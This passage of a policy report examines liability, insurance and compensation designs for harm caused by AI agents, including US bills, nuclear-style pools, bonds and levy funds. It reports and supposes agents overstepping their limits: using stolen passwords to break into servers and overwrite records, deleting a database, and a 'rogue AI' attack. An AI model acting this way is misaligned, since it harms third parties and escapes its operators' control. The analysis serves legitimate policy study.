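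Hawley wants higher criminal penalties, and Murphy has warned that the heads of large AI companies could "face prison time". MeriTalk gives no figures for the proposed sentences or fines. Under the current CFAA, a first offence of recklessly causing damage after an intentional break-in carries up to five years in prison.

Under the bill, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Victims can already sue under the CFAA if their losses reach $5,000 in a year, and the bill could let them sue operators in the same way. Those losses include the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, but don't clearly include money that identity thieves take from people whose data leaked.

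The CFAA also bars victims from suing under it for negligent software design. A developer sued for releasing an agent without reasonable safeguards could argue that this exclusion applies, so the bill would need to override it or create a separate claim.

### One break-in under both standards

Suppose the bookkeeping company tells its agent to download last month's invoices from a glove supplier's website. When the login fails, the agent finds an employee's password in a leaked list, enters the supplier's server and overwrites its order records. The supplier spends $40,000 restoring them.

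Under the current CFAA, the supplier would probably lose a claim against either company, because nobody at the bookkeeping company or the developer meant the agent to use a stolen password. Under the bill, the result would depend on what each company knew and did beforehand. The table assumes that recklessness refers to the operator's conduct:

| What happened before the break-in | Bookkeeping company (operator) | Developer |
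|---|---|---|
| The developer's filter blocked most uses of stolen passwords, and there had been no warning | Probably not liable | Probably not liable if the filter was reasonable |
| The agent had tried leaked passwords the week before, and a manager saw this but left it running | Probably liable | Probably not liable if the filter was reasonable |
| The developer's tests showed that the agent often used stolen passwords, but it released the agent without a filter or warning | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
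| The bookkeeping company switched off the filter to save time | Probably liable if it understood the risk | Depends on whether it should have let customers do this |

In the first case, the supplier may have to bear the $40,000, as victims can under negligence law when everyone has been careful. In the third, the bookkeeping company's contract may still make it pay. Dickinson Wright quotes a large AI provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can't transfer criminal guilt, but it could shift some of the cost.

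The bill would not help with most of the other breaches. It concerns hacking, so it doesn't cover the $138 shoes or the two $480 glove orders. It probably wouldn't cover PocketOS either, because the agent there used a valid token.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California already bars the argument that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

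This law doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The glove supplier would still have to prove its claim, and the defendant could still argue that it didn't cause the loss, couldn't have foreseen it or shared the fault with others. The bookkeeping company couldn't argue that "the agent did it by itself", but it could argue that no careful company would have expected the agent to look for a stolen password. Courts will have to distinguish between these arguments, which can sound very similar.

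The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill for lawmakers that would also rule out autonomy as a defence. It goes further by making the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which wouldn't include a $40,000 repair bill.

### A duty of loyalty to the user

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he published as a draft in June 2026, would instead require agents to act in the user's best interest and protect the user's data. A summary of the draft, quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, calls for "fiduciary-like" behaviour, meaning the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client. The FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright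 Tremaine (2026).

Human agents already owe their principals a duty of loyalty, and Warner's proposal would create a similar duty for software agents. It would apply, for example, if a vendor's agent steered the clinic to an expensive supplier because the supplier paid the vendor a commission. But an agent that orders the wrong pump by mistake may not breach that duty.

The duty also doesn't protect strangers. In the Singapore example, Alice's booking assistant was arguably serving her interests when it broke into the cloud host's servers. Loyalty to the user needs to be combined with limits that protect everyone else.

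Warner's proposal would also affect disputes like Amazon's. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), it would give agents open and secure access to a range of online platforms and let users change agents without losing access to certain platforms. A large shop could then find it harder to ban an agent just for competing with the shop's own. CBS News reports that the draft would also protect businesses from unauthorised agents, which the registry could help with.

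### The case against the Hawley–Murphy bill

Some critics object to punishing a company for a crime it didn't intend. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, compares the proposal to making a car manufacturer liable when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison is fair when criminals misuse an agent, because they chose to attack. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where the agent acted without anyone telling it to commit a crime.

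Hawley replies that agents are products, and that people who make a product recklessly should pay for the harm. This is a good argument for compensation but a weaker one for prison, because manufacturers of faulty products usually pay damages and go to prison only in serious cases. "Had reason to know" is an especially low standard for a crime. Congress could keep it for civil claims and require actual knowledge for criminal charges. That would match Hawley's op-ed, in which he wrote about prosecuting companies that know what their agents can do.

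The duty to include "reasonable safeguards" is hard to apply to open models, because once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor it, withdraw access or stop people from removing its safeguards. Publishing a capable model could become too risky if the safeguards had to withstand removal, but the duty would achieve little if developers could meet it with safeguards that anyone can easily remove. A possible compromise is to judge the developer by the risks it could have tested for before release and treat whoever removes the safeguards as responsible for the result.

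RedState also argues that heavy liability would discourage development during a technological race with China. Two Republicans at the September hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, also stressed competition with China. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, had warned that two earlier Hawley bills would set back American AI and the economy. One of those bills would have let people sue over harm from AI systems as they do over other products.

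Hawley predicted at the hearing that liability would make developers "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models, which is the purpose of liability. A careful company has little to fear from a rule against recklessness. The duty to provide reasonable safeguards is a greater concern because it is as vague as the "reasonable steps" in Australia's proposed offence, and it would need the same kind of detailed standards.

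Another risk is that companies will disclose less, because a prosecutor could use a report as frank as OpenAI's to show that a company had reason to know. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommended at the hearing that developers preserve their agents' written reasoning. A legal duty to keep those records would make it harder for a company to protect itself by deleting them.

### Prospects in the new Congress

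Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the September hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. RedState thought the bill was unlikely to advance so late in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse, but its sponsors, Hawley and Murphy, can introduce it again because their terms run until 2031.

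The main obstacle is President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI. If he vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's. The Democrats there were more interested in mandatory safety standards, and Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord because companies could stop being "morally bound" by it.

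*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan proposed a competing bill in October, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The CLAIM Act is aimed more directly at helping people in the bakery's position, who have no contract with anyone in the chain.

Anthropic is lobbying for a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop the release of a model. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the department could do so only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. Such a law might prevent a disaster, but the break-in at the glove supplier would be far below its threshold.

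## Who pays: insurance, reserves and compensation funds

The glove supplier whose order records an agent overwrote could win a judgment for its full $40,000 and still receive nothing. The company that owes the money may be bankrupt, or in a country where the judgment is hard to enforce. It may also appeal for years while the supplier pays for the repairs itself. In other cases, the supplier may never find out whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article on identifying AI agents, calls this the "Which AI Did It?" problem. Agents can copy themselves, split up and merge, and what looks like one agent may be several copies running on different models.

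Victims also need money at two different times. The supplier has to pay technicians within days to restore its records. Compensation for lost sales usually comes much later, because someone must first establish who is liable and for how much. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, often quickly, while liability insurance pays people the policyholder has harmed, normally after a settlement or judgment.

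Victims can receive money long before the last lawsuit ends. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had to leave their homes and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers could pay the first families quickly because a special law had required the money to be in place beforehand. No such law exists for AI agents, so most victims depend on whatever ordinary insurance the responsible company has.

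### What ordinary policies still cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they neither expressly covered nor excluded losses it caused. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026. Insurers had not charged for that risk and mostly couldn't measure it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and gains if businesses lose confidence in their existing policies.

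Insurers are removing silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses because it doesn't exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, released three forms that insurers can add to general liability policies. One of them, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) caused by generative AI, according to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any system that is trained on data and can create text or code. An agent built on a language model meets that definition.

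This form makes little difference to someone like the bakery, because general liability policies rarely covered purely financial losses anyway. Some insurers want much broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude every claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover, and with it the money to pay the victim, merely because the victim alleges that an agent was involved.

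More than 60 US insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report cites an article in The Information saying that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April 2026. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* puts the approval rate at just over 41% and the refusal rate at less than 1%. Requests still awaiting a decision may account for much of the difference in approval rates.

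Insurers that have permission to use an AI exclusion may not use it. AIG, one of the largest, has said it has no current plans to. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) noted in July that nobody would know how common the exclusions were until policies came up for renewal. By November they were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses hadn't checked their cover, according to Lucas in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026). ISO is drafting exclusions specifically for agents. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026).

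Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover security failures caused by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. Insurers also tend to write cyber policies with intruders in mind. PocketOS's own agent used a valid token to delete the company's database, so an insurer could argue that no security failure had occurred.

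### What specialist insurers sell

A few companies sell insurance written for AI. AIUC covers customers for up to $50 million each, but only if they are certified under its own safety standard, AIUC-1, which requires outside tests every quarter. Armilla covers up to $25 million for errors, poor performance and breaches of regulations. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below a level agreed in advance.

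Some of this cover is unavailable to the businesses that most need it. The insurer AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models. The dental clinic's bookkeeping company, which uses someone else's model, would not qualify. Some insurers also exclude any failure that affects many customers at once. Even Trout and colleagues, who want far more AI insurance, advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier.

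The largest developers can't buy enough cover either. CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI has up to about $300 million of cover for AI risks, while some claims against developers run into the billions. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through subsidiaries called captives, which set money aside, but that money is still the developer's own.

Good figures on insurance claims are missing. Testudo, another specialist insurer, counted almost eleven times as many US lawsuits over generative AI by 2025 as in 2021, but that total covers everything from copyright to defamation and doesn't show what insurers paid. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in London, acknowledged that most answers to its 2025 survey reflected opinion, not data. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the fears about insurability are exaggerated.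 They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. They may be right, but CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

### How US nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

Lawmakers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk of a nuclear accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, now the most common model in proposals for AI. Under the Act, the plant's owner bears all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it must give up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier was at fault.

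The money comes in layers. These are the amounts in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
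| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that the money may not be enough | 5% more, about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, the limit of the industry's liability. An operator pays its insurer an average of about $1.5 million a year per site for the private layer, but owes nothing for the shared layer until an accident happens. Operators then split the damage above the private layer, paying for each reactor in proportion to its maximum, under a formula in US federal regulations (eCFR). If an accident caused $2.4 billion of damage, the plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and operators would owe $20 million for each of the 95 reactors.

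Larger accidents would take longer to pay for because no reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year. At that rate, collecting the full shared layer and surcharge would take about seven years. A federal court must also approve an order of priority once payments exceed 15% of the funds. Beyond the cap, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief but doesn't guarantee any or specify a source of funding.

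No accident has yet required the shared layer. Three Mile Island cost about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well below the private insurance limit. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The damage from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation in 2011, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims might get less money, and wait longer for it, through ordinary lawsuits.

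### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims couldn't sue anyone else. The 2026 report by Trout and colleagues suggests a mutual fund owned by developers and backed by the government. CSIS sketches a scheme with about $500 million of private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

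CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a scheme now but put it into effect in stages. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes the nuclear law as its model, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance along similar lines. Experts at a Washington panel in October 2026 noted that the risk would be hard to price because AI changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses (Keith, *Panel*, 2026).

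The nuclear law would have to change in several ways to cover AI agents. The 95 reactors are at known sites, and a single agency licenses them. AI agents run inside a very large number of businesses, and one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of them on the same day. The law would need to define which failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies the event. Poor definitions could delay payment for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

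There are also far fewer companies to share the cost. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models for over 80% of business use. If six developers had to fund a $20 billion layer of coverage, each would owe more than $3 billion after a disaster. If the developer at fault went bankrupt, the other five would owe $4 billion each.

The nuclear law makes the company that operates the reactor liable, while Trout's proposal would make the AI developer liable, whose position is closer to that of the reactor's manufacturer. Developers are richer and easier to find than most deployers. But if only the developer is liable, a bookkeeping company that carelessly gave its agent every client's password would owe the victims nothing.

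### Bonds, companies run by agents, and levies

A simpler design would require deployers to secure money for victims before each agent starts work. The deployer could put cash in a reserve or buy a bond, which is another company's promise to pay victims up to a fixed amount. The bond company then recovers the money from the deployer. Nuclear law gives operators some choice like this. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, accepts self-insurance and other proof of financial responsibility for the first layer of coverage.

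In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes that agents deposit digital tokens and forfeit some of them if they break the rules. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and Ruan works for the foundation behind the token. Forfeiture punishes a breach, but it helps victims only if the rules require the forfeited tokens to go to them. The tokens might also lose value after a serious incident, when victims need them most.

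If each agent requires a deposit, the total depends on how the law counts agents. About 1,200 agents took part in the message exchanges before and during the Hugging Face attack. At $10,000 each, their deposits would have totaled $12 million, but only $10,000 if the law had treated them as one system. It makes more sense to base the deposit on what the whole system can reach, so that a purchasing agent with a $500 limit needs a much smaller deposit than one that can delete other companies' data.

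*How to Count AIs* proposes a different solution to the counting problem, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a legal entity owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Every action would lead back to an identifiable owner, and a victim would have someone to sue even if nobody knew which copy of a model had acted. The article also predicts that the AIs running an A-corp would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because they would depend on its property to achieve those goals. The A-corp would then respond to the threat of liability much as an ordinary company does.

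That prediction is untested. An A-corp also makes it easier to identify a defendant but does not ensure that the defendant has any money. If its owners have limited liability, as shareholders normally do, they could run a risky agent through an A-corp with almost nothing in its account. The law would therefore need to require minimum assets or insurance.

A levy fund would pay victims first and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Many countries have similar funds for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, with the cost spread across motor insurance. For AI, the levy could fall on developers' revenue or on sales of agent software.

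Deciding who owes how much could be difficult. Under an international nuclear agreement, the United States must contribute to a supplementary compensation pool if an accident in a member country exhausts that country's own scheme. Congress decided in 2007 that nuclear equipment suppliers should bear the US share, but in February 2025 the Department of Energy was still working on the formula for dividing it among them.

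### A $40 million loss

Suppose the bookkeeping company's agent uses a stolen password to enter an online sales platform and corrupts the order records of 2,000 small shops. The shops, which have no contract with anyone behind the agent, lose $40 million, an average of $20,000 each. They need $8 million of this immediately to restore their records and keep trading. The other $32 million is lost business.

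The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- After three years, a court orders the bookkeeping company to pay the full $40 million. It has $2 million and no other creditors.
- Liability insurers pay only after the judgment. The bond company and the levy fund pay within a month of receiving proof of urgent losses.
- The bond is for $1 million, and its issuer holds $1 million of the bookkeeping company's money as security.
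- The A-corp owns $500,000, which the bookkeeping company took out of its $2 million, and has limited liability.
- Under the nuclear-style scheme, the developer is liable instead and has $500 million of insurance. Its insurer pays urgent costs within a month, as insurers did at Three Mile Island, and the rest within a year.
- The levy fund pays all urgent costs within a month and 80% of the other losses within a year. It has first claim on any money recovered.

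| Design | Paid in the first month | Paid in the end | Unpaid | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | $2 million | $38 million | Bookkeeping company |
| Cyber policy that pays at most $500,000 for AI | $0 | $2.5 million | $37.5 million | Insurer, then bookkeeping company |
| Specialist policy for $25 million | $0 | $27 million | $13 million | Insurer $25 million, bookkeeping company $2 million |
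| Nuclear-style scheme | $8 million | $40 million | $0 | Developer's insurer |
| Bond | $1 million | $2 million | $38 million | Bookkeeping company, through the bond |
| A-corp | $0 | $500,000 | $39.5 million | A-corp |
| Levy fund | $8 million | $33.6 million | $6.4 million | Levy payers $31.6 million, bookkeeping company $2 million |

With the bond, the shops receive $1 million three years earlier, but their total doesn't increase because the bond's issuer recovers the money from the same small company. With the A-corp, the shops are worse off than with an ordinary lawsuit because they can no longer collect from the rest of the bookkeeping company's money.

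The nuclear-style scheme performs best, if it applies. Trout's version is for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, and a $40 million loss might not count as either. The shops would then be in the position described in the first row, unless the bookkeeping company had its own insurance. Even if the scheme did apply, the loss would use only 8% of the developer's private cover, so the shared layer would not be needed.

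If nobody could establish whose agent had corrupted the records, the levy fund would be the only one of these designs to pay anything, and it would bear the full $33.6 million. But if the law required the bookkeeping company to have the $25 million policy, the fund could pay the shops early and later recover $27 million from the company and its insurer, leaving levy payers to cover only $6.6 million.

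### Would companies take less care?

Someone whose losses fall on others may be less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Moral hazard is a common objection to insurance and compensation funds, but companies without insurance can have the same problem. Discussing early nuclear operators, Reddy, a commentator on AI liability, argues that once the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, spending more on safety no longer reduces what the company can expect to lose.

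Suppose a safeguard costs the bookkeeping company $100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of the $40 million loss from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth having because it prevents an average of $200,000 of damage a year. But if the company has only $2 million and no insurance, it can lose no more than that $2 million, so the safeguard saves it an average of just $10,000 a year and it has no financial reason to buy it. If the company has a $25 million policy that is accurately priced, the safeguard should lower its yearly premium by about $125,000, which is more than the safeguard costs.

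Insurance encourages safeguards only if the insurer can check them and sets premiums accordingly. Cyber insurers often failed to do this. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, discussed by CSIS, found that these insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. The ransoms they covered may even have financed further attacks.

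A levy fund charges a careless company the same rate as a careful one, which weakens the incentive to be careful. The fund could charge more after an incident, but that may not deter a company close to bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance would help, since a company with a bad record would have to find an insurer willing to cover it. The shared layer of nuclear accident cover also charges every reactor equally, whoever caused the accident, but this gives operators a reason to watch one another's safety. AI developers could monitor one another in the same way if they were willing to show competitors how they protect their systems.

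### Setting a price without past claims

If the yearly chance of a $25 million claim is 0.2%, the insurer must charge at least $50,000 a year in premiums to break even. If the chance is 2%, it must charge at least $500,000. For most agents, nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. The size of claims is just as uncertain. CSIS lists losses from C$812 for Air Canada to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement for Anthropic. Past claims may also be a poor guide because agents' abilities are changing quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

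They suggest testing each system directly, as some cyber insurers do when they hire people to attack a client's network. If tests showed that one agent exceeds its limits ten times as often as another, the insurer could charge more to cover it. Insurers would still need records of real incidents to estimate how often such a breach costs $25 million. Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues want a shared database of these, modelled on the confidential reports that pilots make about near-accidents.

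CSIS also wants governments to license private organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the paper. Connecticut will start a trial in July 2027 with up to five such organisations. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company isn't liable for the kinds of harm the verification covers. Victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hid risks. That would make insurance easier to price, but partly because more victims would go uncompensated.

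Collecting the money after an accident avoids much of the pricing problem. Nuclear operators could create their shared layer without predicting the cost of a meltdown because they agreed to divide the actual bill. A levy can also rise or fall with claims. But companies must be able to pay when the bill arrives. That is reasonable to expect of a regulated power company, but less so of an AI start-up that may not exist in five years.

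### Small firms and open models

Requirements that a large company hardly notices can keep a small one from using agents. A dental clinic can't set aside $1 million so that an agent can order gloves, and quarterly tests might cost more than the agent saves. Deposits and insurance would have to depend on what the agent can access. The vendor could also insure all its customers under one policy, sparing each a separate assessment. But the policy would need a high limit, because one faulty update could produce claims from every customer.

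The nuclear law exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from contributing to the shared layer. They need at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government covers damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. Small AI developers could have a similar exemption, but company size is a worse guide to danger than reactor size. A small company's agent with administrator access to a hospital's systems may do more harm than a large company's shopping assistant.

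Developers who publish open models would find these designs especially hard to meet. They may earn nothing from a model and can't see who uses it, so an insurer would have little to assess. A requirement to carry $500 million of insurance would stop a university from publishing a model, and a levy on revenue would collect nothing from the university. Exempting open models entirely would make companies that sell access to their models pay for damage done with free ones.

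The duty could fall on whoever runs the open model commercially, since that company has customers, revenue and control over the agent's access. Companies that rent out the computers on which agents run could also pay part of the levy. Neither measure would reach a hobbyist who runs an agent at home. A victim of that agent would need the fund to pay even though the hobbyist had contributed nothing, just as a pedestrian hit by an uninsured driver can receive compensation.
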